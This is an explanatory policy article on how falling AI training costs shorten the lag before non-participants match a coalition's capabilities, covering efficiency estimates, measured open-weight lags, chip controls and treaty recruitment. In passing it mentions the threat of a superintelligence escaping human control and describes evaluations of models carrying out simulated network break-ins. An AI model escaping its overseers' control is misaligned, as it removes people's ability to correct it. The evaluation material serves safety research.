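# Recruiting more states or tightening controls: how an AI coalition can respond as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to train

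## What is the capability lag, and what choice does a shrinking one force on a coalition?

The capability lag is the time between the first AI system with a given ability and the first comparable system outside a coalition's control. A coalition here is a group of states that accept common limits on AI, or that jointly control inputs to it such as chips. A non-participant is a state outside the coalition's rules, or an actor based in such a state. The lag matters because a coalition's limits bind only its members. If they agree to lock away a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, a laboratory elsewhere can still train an equivalent later, so the coalition has only until then to act on the danger.

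How long that takes depends mostly on training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the total calculation used to make a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a given amount of calculation yields. For example, suppose a family burns 90 liters of fuel driving to a distant town, and their neighbor has only 10. If engines became three times as economical every year, the trip would take 30 liters next year and 10 the year after, so the neighbor would arrive two years after the family. Fuel stands for training compute, the engine's economy for algorithmic efficiency, the town for some ability of an AI system, and the two years for the capability lag.

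The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb that the best-equipped outsider waits log(C/c) ÷ log(g) years, where C is the number of operations the first system took, c is the number the outsider can muster, and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a historical rate of threefold a year. At that rate, an outsider with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits a little over four years. At a fivefold rate, the wait is a little under three years.

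Steady efficiency gains (a constant g) do not shorten the lag from one capability to the next. If the leader keeps a hundred times the outsider's compute and efficiency triples every year, each new capability reaches the outsider after about four years. The lag shrinks when efficiency gains speed up or when outsiders' stocks of chips grow faster than the leader's. It can also disappear suddenly if a developer publishes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) or a thief copies the parameters.

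OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's chips running for a week. He said he could now train a model that beats GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for $73, in about three hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, through cheaper hardware and better methods combined.

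### The leader pulls ahead and the danger still spreads

Falling training costs need not erode the leader's position, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, money buys operations, and operations yield performance. They write this as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is what a developer spends on training compute, f_h is the price performance of the hardware, f_a is algorithmic efficiency and p is the measured performance of the finished model. Both functions rise over time, which lowers the cost of reaching a given performance. An image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite two trends that together explain nearly all of this drop. Operations per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute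 needed for that task every nine months, for a combined reduction in cost of roughly 160-fold over four years.

Hold performance fixed and the price falls, so more actors can afford it. This is the access effect. Hold the budget fixed and performance rises, which is the performance effect. In the driving example, the neighbor reaches the town after two years on 10 liters, and by then the family's 90 liters would carry them nine times as far. (AI has diminishing returns, so nine times the effective compute does not buy nine times the ability, but the family is still out in front.)

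Pilz and colleagues describe how three actors reach an unnamed "Capability X" as training becomes more efficient. At first, nobody can train a model that has it. Then a large investor can, followed by a secondary actor with a moderate budget, such as a small company, and eventually an individual. Heim and Pilz add in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that by the time the secondary actor has X, the large investor has already reached a more dangerous capability Y. X therefore spreads even though the leader keeps its lead. They call the time between the first appearance of X and its reproduction by many others the critical period.

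Relaxing the model's simplifying assumptions can lengthen or shorten the lag. The model holds each actor's budget constant, but leaders have raised theirs steeply. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The model also gives every actor the same efficiency gains, although the leading developers have largely stopped publishing their methods. Correcting either assumption lengthens the lag. But the model also assumes that actors can use only the AI systems they train themselves, when outsiders can also get them through open-weight releases and industrial espionage, which shortens the lag. A performance ceiling would shorten it too, because once further gains stop being useful for a task, the leader can no longer pull ahead on it and everyone else catches up.

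Being ahead does not guarantee safety. A leader's stronger model may find flaws in software before a weaker model can exploit them, but this advantage may not hold in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to develop. Some biological tools may never need a large investor. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3.

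### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy analyst Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of aim for government policy. A frontier target concerns the most capable systems at any given time. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage, even after the best models have advanced well beyond it.

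A government with a frontier target, which covers only the best models of any given year, always knows roughly whom to watch. Training such a model takes a world-class cluster, perhaps hundreds of thousands of leading chips, and few actors can build one. With a fixed-capability target, which covers any model that reaches a set level of capability, the list of suspects grows every year. Toner imagines a world in which advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the uranium needed for a bomb. Inspectors would start with the large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective. With AI, she writes, a gaming chip in a laptop can often handle a task that needed a world-class cluster only a couple of years earlier.

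Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reach the same view with a different argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Limits on an absolute level of capability would apply to ever smaller actors, perhaps eventually to individual citizens, which they judge impractical and undesirable. Limits on relative performance may stay feasible for longer.

The distinction therefore determines which responses can last. Export controls on chips, Toner's own example, are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can assemble a frontier cluster. Depending on its purpose, the same rule can be a sound long-term policy or a stopgap.

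If the members of the most ambitious coalitions halt their own development, however, they give up the performance effect while the access effect continues for everyone else. The frontier they were protecting stops moving, and outsiders get closer to it each year. Pilz and colleagues expect pauses to work only while few actors have access to the capability in question. Scher and colleagues agree and estimate that with a threefold yearly gain, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor also shrinks threefold a year, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. They conclude that a halt must also restrict research on algorithms, to hold down g in the rule of thumb.

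### Three kinds of coalition

The length of the lag also depends on who is left outside, and here existing and proposed coalitions differ a great deal.

One kind is a supply-chain alliance led by a single power. The current example is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim as building a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China on AI supply chains. Ten governments, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a further declaration in November 2026. According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, it commits them to stronger safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of sensitive AI technologies. An alliance like this can slow down outsiders, of which China is the nearest and strongest, by keeping inputs from them, but it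 does not ask its members to build less. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported.

A second kind is an agreement led by the United States and China to halt or slow development. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted one in full. It would prohibit training runs above a set size, move large groups of chips into monitored facilities and give decisions to a small executive council whose first members would be the two powers. They expect that the pair could draw in nearly every other state by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure and, if needed, imposing sanctions. The lag explains the choice of partners. They estimate that a US pause alone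 would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a US–China pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain a couple of years.

The two governments are far from this. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, the US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement limits what AI either country can train.

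The third kind is a broad treaty, open to all states, which all help write its rules. If everyone joined, the only outsiders left would be covert projects and criminals, and the lag would be as long as possible. But such a treaty needs the consent of the states with the most to give up. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A treaty without the United States would have no lag to manage, since the first dangerous system would probably come from a non-participant. The rules would also need frequent revision if training keeps getting cheaper. Scher and colleagues limit how many parties must approve a change so that the rules stay flexible. A treaty that gives every member a say in amendments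 would be harder to keep up to date.

### The four responses, and the choice between them

Bernardi and colleagues describe AI harm as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, and that use causes an initial harm, which leads to wider damage. A coalition with a shrinking lag can intervene at different links in this chain.

The coalition can recruit more states, which reduces the number of outsiders. Each new member brings its companies and chips under the rules, so the lag is then measured to the next non-participant to reach the capability.

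The coalition can cover smaller training runs by lowering its compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which developers must report a run, accept monitoring or stop. It has to lower the threshold again whenever better algorithms let a smaller run produce the same capability.

Tying controls to a model's capabilities or deployment changes when they apply. A capability trigger takes effect once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, however little compute was used to train it. A deployment control governs who may use, host, export or release a model after training.

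Finally, the coalition can use its remaining lead to build defenses that reduce the harm done when the lag ends. Its members might harden critical software or screen orders for synthetic DNA during what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, the period between when a dangerous capability is first seen and when it becomes widely available.

A coalition with a lag of ten years could do all of this in sequence, negotiating first and building defenses afterwards. If the lag is only one or two years, it has to divide the same limited time and political goodwill among these responses. Spending a year recruiting another chip-producing state would use up at least half of the lag, and the new member may have joined on the understanding that the rules would stay loose. Defenses, by contrast, do nothing to delay anyone, and if they aren't ready in time, the coalition has little else to rely on.

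Scher and colleagues think that defense cannot be the main response. Some attacks may stay cheap to mount and infeasible to stop, and even where defenders eventually win, AI systems may for a time be able to attack infrastructure that nobody has hardened yet. Toner thinks that indefinite restriction cannot be the main response either, because it leads to surveillance of everyone and still fails. They disagree less than it seems, because they are concerned with different dangers. Scher and colleagues are trying to prevent a superintelligence that escapes human control, a risk Toner sets aside at the end of her essay. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in bad hands but none of dealing with machines smarter than themselves.

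## How fast is the lag shrinking, and how much time is left?

Researchers agree that training a model to a given capability takes less compute every year, but their estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 3x to about 60x. An outsider with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about four years to match the leader's current capability at the lowest estimate, and about one year at the highest.

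### Estimates of the yearly gain

The 3x figure is the oldest, and it describes a period that has ended. Anson Ho and colleagues published it in 2024, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, using data on models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers now add a substantial second stage, post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason step by step.

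*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) includes newer models. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, are hard to use for comparisons over long periods, because strong models get nearly everything right on old tests and weak models get nearly everything wrong on new ones. Ho and colleagues therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. They assume that model m scores σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)) on benchmark b, where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

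They then relate capability to compute as C_m = k·log(F_m) + q, where F_m is the model's training compute, k is how much capability rises with log compute, and q is the quality of the methods and data. If q rises by Δ in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δ/k) times less compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of such estimates, Ho gives the main result as 6x a year, with intervals that run from 2x to 50x across model families. The range is wide partly because k sits inside an exponential, so a small error in k can cause a large error in the result, and the main analysis estimates k from only 12 models, all versions of Meta's Llama.

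The highest figures come from Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he measures how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls after some model has first reached it. He used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that averages ten benchmarks into one index. For each level of the index, he picked out the models that set a new low in training compute and fitted a line through them. The median rate across levels is 16x a year, and an average with his own weights is 57x, which he rounds to 60x. Two models in the Qwen series show what such a rate looks like. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and beat it. (It also writes so much more text while reasoning that it costs more to run.)

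These estimates differ partly because they count different models. Unlike the leader, a developer who is catching up can train on text that a stronger model wrote, and already knows that the goal is reachable. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models trained on stronger models' text, while Scher included them because outsiders will use whatever help they can get. Scher's approach is therefore more relevant to a coalition worried about outsiders.

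The data are also thin. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and Scher's rates for single levels of the index run from 2x to nearly 30,000x a year. The trend line for the highest rate starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and nobody thinks that methods improved tenfold in that week. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and one Llama model. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and Shah withdrew that objection.

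Shah still thinks the method overstates catch-up, because developers tune newer models to the tests and because reasoning models shift compute from training to running. But he also considers 3x too low. Scher then predicted that matching a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would take about 20 times less compute after a year, and Shah predicted about 13 times less. Their forecasts are much closer to each other than either is to the 2024 figure. The year is over, but the forecasts are hard to settle because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

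Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is now 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. He says this guess could easily change from day to day.

### From a yearly gain to a number of years

The rule of thumb log(C/c) ÷ log(g) holds the outsider's compute c constant. If c instead grows by a factor h each year, the outsider has c·h^t operations after t years, while efficiency gains have cut the number it needs from C to C/g^t. The outsider catches up when the two are equal, which means (g·h)^t = C/c, or

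lag = ln(C/c) ÷ ln(g·h).

For an outsider who starts with a hundredth of the leader's compute, this gives the following lags.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag if the outsider's compute is constant | Lag if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 6x | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 16x | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 60x | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

If methods improve 3x a year, an outsider that doubles its stock of chips annually shortens the coalition's remaining time by more than a year and a half. At 60x a year, the same growth shortens it by two months. Export controls act on the compute gap and on the outsider's chip growth (h), so they add a lot of time when methods improve slowly and very little when methods improve fast.

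The formula describes an outsider who trains a model alone and from scratch. Many will instead find a shortcut, such as distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. In an early case that Ho describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the BERT model with 3% of the compute. Scher's rates already include some of this copying, so they would be too high for an outsider who cannot use the leader's models at all. A coalition that kept outsiders from using its best models could therefore expect a longer lag than the bottom rows of the table show.

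The formula is irrelevant when a model is stolen or openly released, because an outsider with a copy doesn't have to train anything. A hundredfold disadvantage in compute then hardly matters. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a single cluster of only a few.

The formula also omits effects that lengthen the lag. It applies the same g to everyone, although some methods help only in large training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls these methods compute-dependent. Its main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 20 to 50. Methods that help in training runs of any size, such as layer normalization (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range), each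 cut it by less than a factor of two.

A test of part of this used two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, combining three methods that should help equally at any size matched the baseline's performance with 3.5 times less compute. Two compute-dependent methods cut efficiency to 67% and 52% of the baseline in the smaller model, but only to 93% and 96% in the larger one. That improvement fits the theory, though neither method overtook the baseline. The gain from the other three methods fell to 1.8x in the larger model, which is odd if they help equally at any size. Both models are also tiny by current standards, so the claim about large gains at large scale rests mostly on figures from earlier papers.

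If the claim is right, outsiders with little compute wait longer. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year for the leader but only twofold for an outsider with a hundredth of the compute. The outsider then needs 6.6 years instead of 4.2. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a companion article by one of the authors, credits compute-dependent methods with perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain so far. The researcher Tom Davidson disputes how much compute developers need to discover such methods. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford frontier-sized runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than independent researchers can get. Even if Davidson is right about discovery, an outsider who reads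 about a compute-dependent method still needs a large cluster to benefit from it.

### Measured lags

Comparing release dates avoids most of these assumptions. Several groups measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Open-weight models are a convenient stand-in for outsiders because anyone can run them.

The research institute Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, an updated version of the Rosetta Stone scale. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months and 8 points.

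*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured the lag in hacking. AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest eight call for ten or more years of experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

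A second test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. Together, the two tests put the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had previously found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

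AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. When a model stalls partway, the result does not show whether it lacks the hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders found in well-defended real ones. AISI's staff did not tune the open models for the tests, which probably makes the lag look slightly too long. The comparison also stops at closed models from February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and GLM-5.2's result does not predict how soon an open model will match them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

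The general lag that Epoch measures widened from three months to four, while the lag on hacking that AISI measures narrowed. The one-month change in Epoch's average is small enough that the timing of a few releases could explain it.

Measurements since September 2026 also leave it unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months on METR's data about how long a task AI systems can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a 6–7 month lag for GLM-5.3 on a new Epoch index of hacking ability. That is at the long end of AISI's range, but the index is different, so the result does not show that the lag has widened again. The latest figures,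 from 3 December, are in Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177.

Over a longer period, the lag has shrunk. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark. The first capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came four months after OpenAI first previewed a reasoning model. Since then, the lag has stayed between three and six months on most general measurements. The formula predicts a steady lag if efficiency grows at a constant rate and outsiders' compute keeps pace with the leader's.

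The estimate of three or four months may still be too low. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points corresponds to about seven months of progress. The estimates probably differ partly because they measure the lag differently. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts back to the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one. If that closed model was a big jump, an open model that covers only part of the jump is still assigned a short lag. By this count GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, although it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index when the best closed model scored 60.

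The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from May 2026, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of tests for all periods, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

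Open models also fall further behind on harder work. In November, Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* described simulated break-ins run by the testing company Vals. An open DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives, and a restricted OpenAI model met 81%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives (68%) and OpenAI's met 27 (87%).

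All these lags are short compared with those in the table. By the same formula, a four-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of only 1.4-fold at 3x a year, or about fourfold at 60x. The companies behind the best open models are therefore either close to the frontier in compute or making up the difference by copying. Neither is true of an outsider with a hundredth of the leader's resources.

The time a coalition has therefore depends on whether it includes those companies. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so an American-led alliance that excludes China should expect to have months. A coalition of the United States and China would have authority over these developers, so the one to four years in the table would be a better guide if members also stopped their own companies from publishing dangerous models. Amazon Ergo is American, so excluding China would not remove it from the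 list.

### Do small budgets catch up in the end?

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in their working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that the leader's models will not remain much better than others. If they did, even a lead measured in months could be worth a great deal. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarized the paper in a 2026 research brief. Gundlach and his colleagues compare a leader whose training spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 every time. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The comparison uses loss, a model's average error in predicting text.

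The argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute (operations multiplied by efficiency) removes 30% of the remaining avoidable error. That percentage is invented, but the growth rates come from the brief. The computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, and better algorithms double effective compute every eight months, so the meek developer's effective compute grows fourfold a year and the leader's about fourteenfold. The gap between their errors is about 24% of the avoidable error both started with after three years, 10% after ten and 4% after fifteen, even though the leader is spending about $366 million per model by year ten. The leader stays ahead, but the gap shrinks because both eventually have little avoidable error left to remove.

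The weak point is that a small gap in loss may not mean a small gap in what models can do. Gundlach and colleagues concede that a slight edge can decide a contest between adversaries, and hacking is such a contest. They also find that models' scores converge on a broad test of knowledge, but models that both reach the test's maximum score may still differ in other ways. Their model may also fail if developers train on synthetic data or on data chosen during training, since an AI system could then learn skills that no human text contains.

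The assumption that better algorithms help everyone equally is also doubtful. In another paper, which Ho discusses in his Epoch AI review, Gundlach and colleagues measured how much more efficient the transformer is than an older design. The advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for much larger runs, a developer with a fixed budget gains less from each advance than the leader does, and the gap closes later or not at all. Ho warns, however, that applying the result to modern training runs means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

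The gap between open and closed models on Epoch's index grew from 7 points to 8, so there is no sign of convergence yet. This is a poor test of the argument, because the companies behind the best open models spend far more than $1,000 on training.

Convergence would matter most to a coalition that plans to use its stronger models to defend against weaker ones. It changes little for a coalition trying to keep others from reaching a fixed level of capability, because that level becomes cheaper to reach whether or not the leader stays ahead.

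## What does recruiting more states gain, and do stricter rules drive them away?

Without changing its rules, a coalition can lengthen the capability lag by admitting the outsider that would otherwise catch up first. The time gained depends on how soon the next outsider would catch up. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model takes 30,000 chips running for three months, and that three non-participants own 20,000, 5,000 and 1,000 chips. If those stocks stay fixed while methods improve, the rule of thumb gives these lags.

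| Strongest state still outside | Lag at 3x a year | Lag at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips | 4 months | 2 months |
| 5,000 chips | 1.6 years | 9 months |
| 1,000 chips | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |

Recruiting the state with 20,000 chips gains the coalition about 15 months at the slower rate and about 7 months at the faster one. In general the gain is log(c₁/c₂) ÷ log(g) years, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute of the strongest and second-strongest outsiders and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. Recruiting only the two smaller states gains nothing by this measure, because the lag still ends when the largest one catches up. If two outsiders tie for strongest, the coalition gains no time until both have joined.

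As training gets cheaper, each recruit therefore gains the coalition less time, and the coalition needs to recruit more states. If the number of chips needed falls 3x a year, the same model takes 10,000 chips after one year, and only one of the three states could train it. After four years it takes about 370 chips, and all three could. If the number falls 10x a year, all three could train it within 18 months. A coalition with a fixed-capability target has to keep recruiting smaller and smaller states, while one with a frontier target can concentrate on the few with very large clusters.

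### Why some members are worth more than others

Recruiting a country brings in its own chips and can also reduce the compute available to the remaining non-participants, who may be renting chips in its data centers. In a post accompanying the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, MIRI proposes that inspectors at the coalition's monitored facilities also check that nobody outside the coalition is using the chips remotely. The United States took a narrower step in the same direction on 16 November 2026, when its Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to Reuters.

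States that make chips, or the machines for making them, matter even if they own few chips. Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that etch the smallest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory these chips use. If all these suppliers refused to sell to outsiders, the outsiders' stocks would stop growing and then shrink as chips wore out. If methods improved 3x a year, an outsider with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need 4.2 years to catch up with a constant stock, and 5.3 years if its stock shrank by a fifth each year. If methods improved 10x a year, it would need 2 years with a constant stock and 2.2 with a shrinking one. So a supplier state is a more valuable member when methods improve slowly.

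Skilled researchers who move to a state outside the coalition can help it develop better methods faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, so even a few could help a great deal. MIRI wants members to forbid their citizens to fund, staff, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world, and to pay former AI developers to do safer work. The ban would work best on people whose home states belong to the coalition, because those states can arrest them when they return.

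Recruiting a small state can help the coalition even if that state has no chips, chip factories or AI researchers. While it stays outside, a company from a member state could move a forbidden project there, so the coalition's intelligence services have to watch for that. Once it joins, inspectors can visit with its consent and its own agencies can help. MIRI still expects small countries to hesitate, because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have few intelligence services to build on. Under the draft agreement, the members of the executive council, initially the United States and China, would pay the regular budget.

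### What would persuade a state to join

MIRI proposes rewards for joining and penalties for staying out. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial applications. Poorer members would also get technical assistance, and richer ones would share their costs. The coalition would ban imports of AI services from non-member states, so that companies there could not undercut competitors who pay for safety and monitoring. It would also deny those states advanced chips and the equipment to make them. If a state with many chips still refused to join, members could add sanctions and visa bans. MIRI thinks this would usually work, because most such states depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both.

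The import ban is partly meant to counter corporate lobbying against joining the coalition. Companies in a non-participating state could earn huge profits by pushing close to superintelligence, while the rest of the world would share the damage if it went wrong. MIRI expects these companies to urge their governments to stay out, and expects more cautious companies elsewhere to do the same because they fear having to compete with them.

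A member state can leave, but under the draft agreement it would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still act against it afterwards if it raced toward superintelligence. MIRI takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as its precedent for joining and leaving, and wants adherence at least as high. The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea acquired them after having been a party. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this record and consider even one such exception unacceptable for superintelligence, so the draft agreement also allows sabotage and, in extreme cases, the destruction of hardware.

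*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a less sweeping bargain called the Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check whether states apply them. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that pass. This copies an NPT rule under which parties export nuclear material only to states that comply with international safeguards. A state that fails can fix its rules and reapply.

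Belfield would build this in steps. Chipmakers and sellers would first give every advanced chip a unique identity and record each transfer in a registry. He thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft, would be enough to start the registry. Suppliers would then keep custody records and accept random audits. Future chips would contain security features, such as a way to verify their location. Members would withhold chips from states outside the scheme only in the last step.

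He expects states with strict rules at home to support the scheme, because they would not want another country to undercut them by becoming a "compute haven", like a tax haven. Outsiders could not easily prepare by stockpiling chips, because each generation soon becomes outdated. The scheme also needs active support from only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each of the goods covered by the main nuclear export-control group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

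Belfield also describes what could go wrong. Buyers would have a reason to smuggle chips, develop their own or look for methods that need fewer of them. States without effective rules, such as (in 2024) the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent a system that lets only some countries have the chips. China might see it as one more hostile act, although existing US export controls offered it no way to regain access by adopting safety rules.

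Cheaper training weakens both designs. Once a few hundred older chips are enough to reach a dangerous capability, withholding the newest ones no longer prevents it. Belfield says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. Access to chips could still attract states after that point, because they will want many chips to run AI systems for their citizens and companies.

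MIRI is more confident that the barrier will last, writing that a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's hardware advantage. If research yields a 10x gain each year, however, a hundredfold advantage lasts only two years. MIRI's estimate is plausible only if outsiders have to make most of that progress alone, which requires members to stop publishing and sharing the relevant research.

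### What a government's signature cannot do

When a state joins, its government accepts obligations, but private companies and individuals do much of the work that the coalition wants to control. The new member has to pass laws, find the large clusters on its territory and punish violations. If it lacks the means or the will, a developer there may be as free as before. The government may also cheat. According to MIRI, Iran has tried to develop nuclear weapons while a party to the NPT.

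A new member also cannot recall a model that one of its companies has already published. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models, as of mid-2025, whose developers used more compute than the draft agreement would allow, and many of these are openly available. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the open ones, and propose instead to prevent large further training runs that would make them more capable. Recruiting a state with a strong open-model industry therefore helps most before its companies publish anything dangerous.

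### Do strict rules keep states out?

Political scientists distinguish an agreement's breadth, meaning how many states join, from its depth, meaning how much each has to change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that states can soften the trade-off between the two by adding members in sequence. If states vote by simple majority on one pollution limit for everybody, the middle member in effect sets the limit. In a group of eleven states, numbered from the most to the least willing to cut pollution, that member is state 6. If only the five most willing states belong, it is state 3, and the limit is much stricter, but the other six states don't cooperate at all.

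The argument by Downs and colleagues implies that a coalition should start with the most committed states and admit others as they become willing to accept the existing standard. They tested their claims against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off depends on having one limit for all members. Many agreements have no common limit. Governments set different emission limits for each member of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and the founders of the 1947 trade agreement GATT welcomed some of the most protectionist states in the world. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a list of members with a separate limit for each, and bargaining continues until every invited state accepts. The trade-off then disappears, and a broader agreement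 can be deeper than a narrow one.

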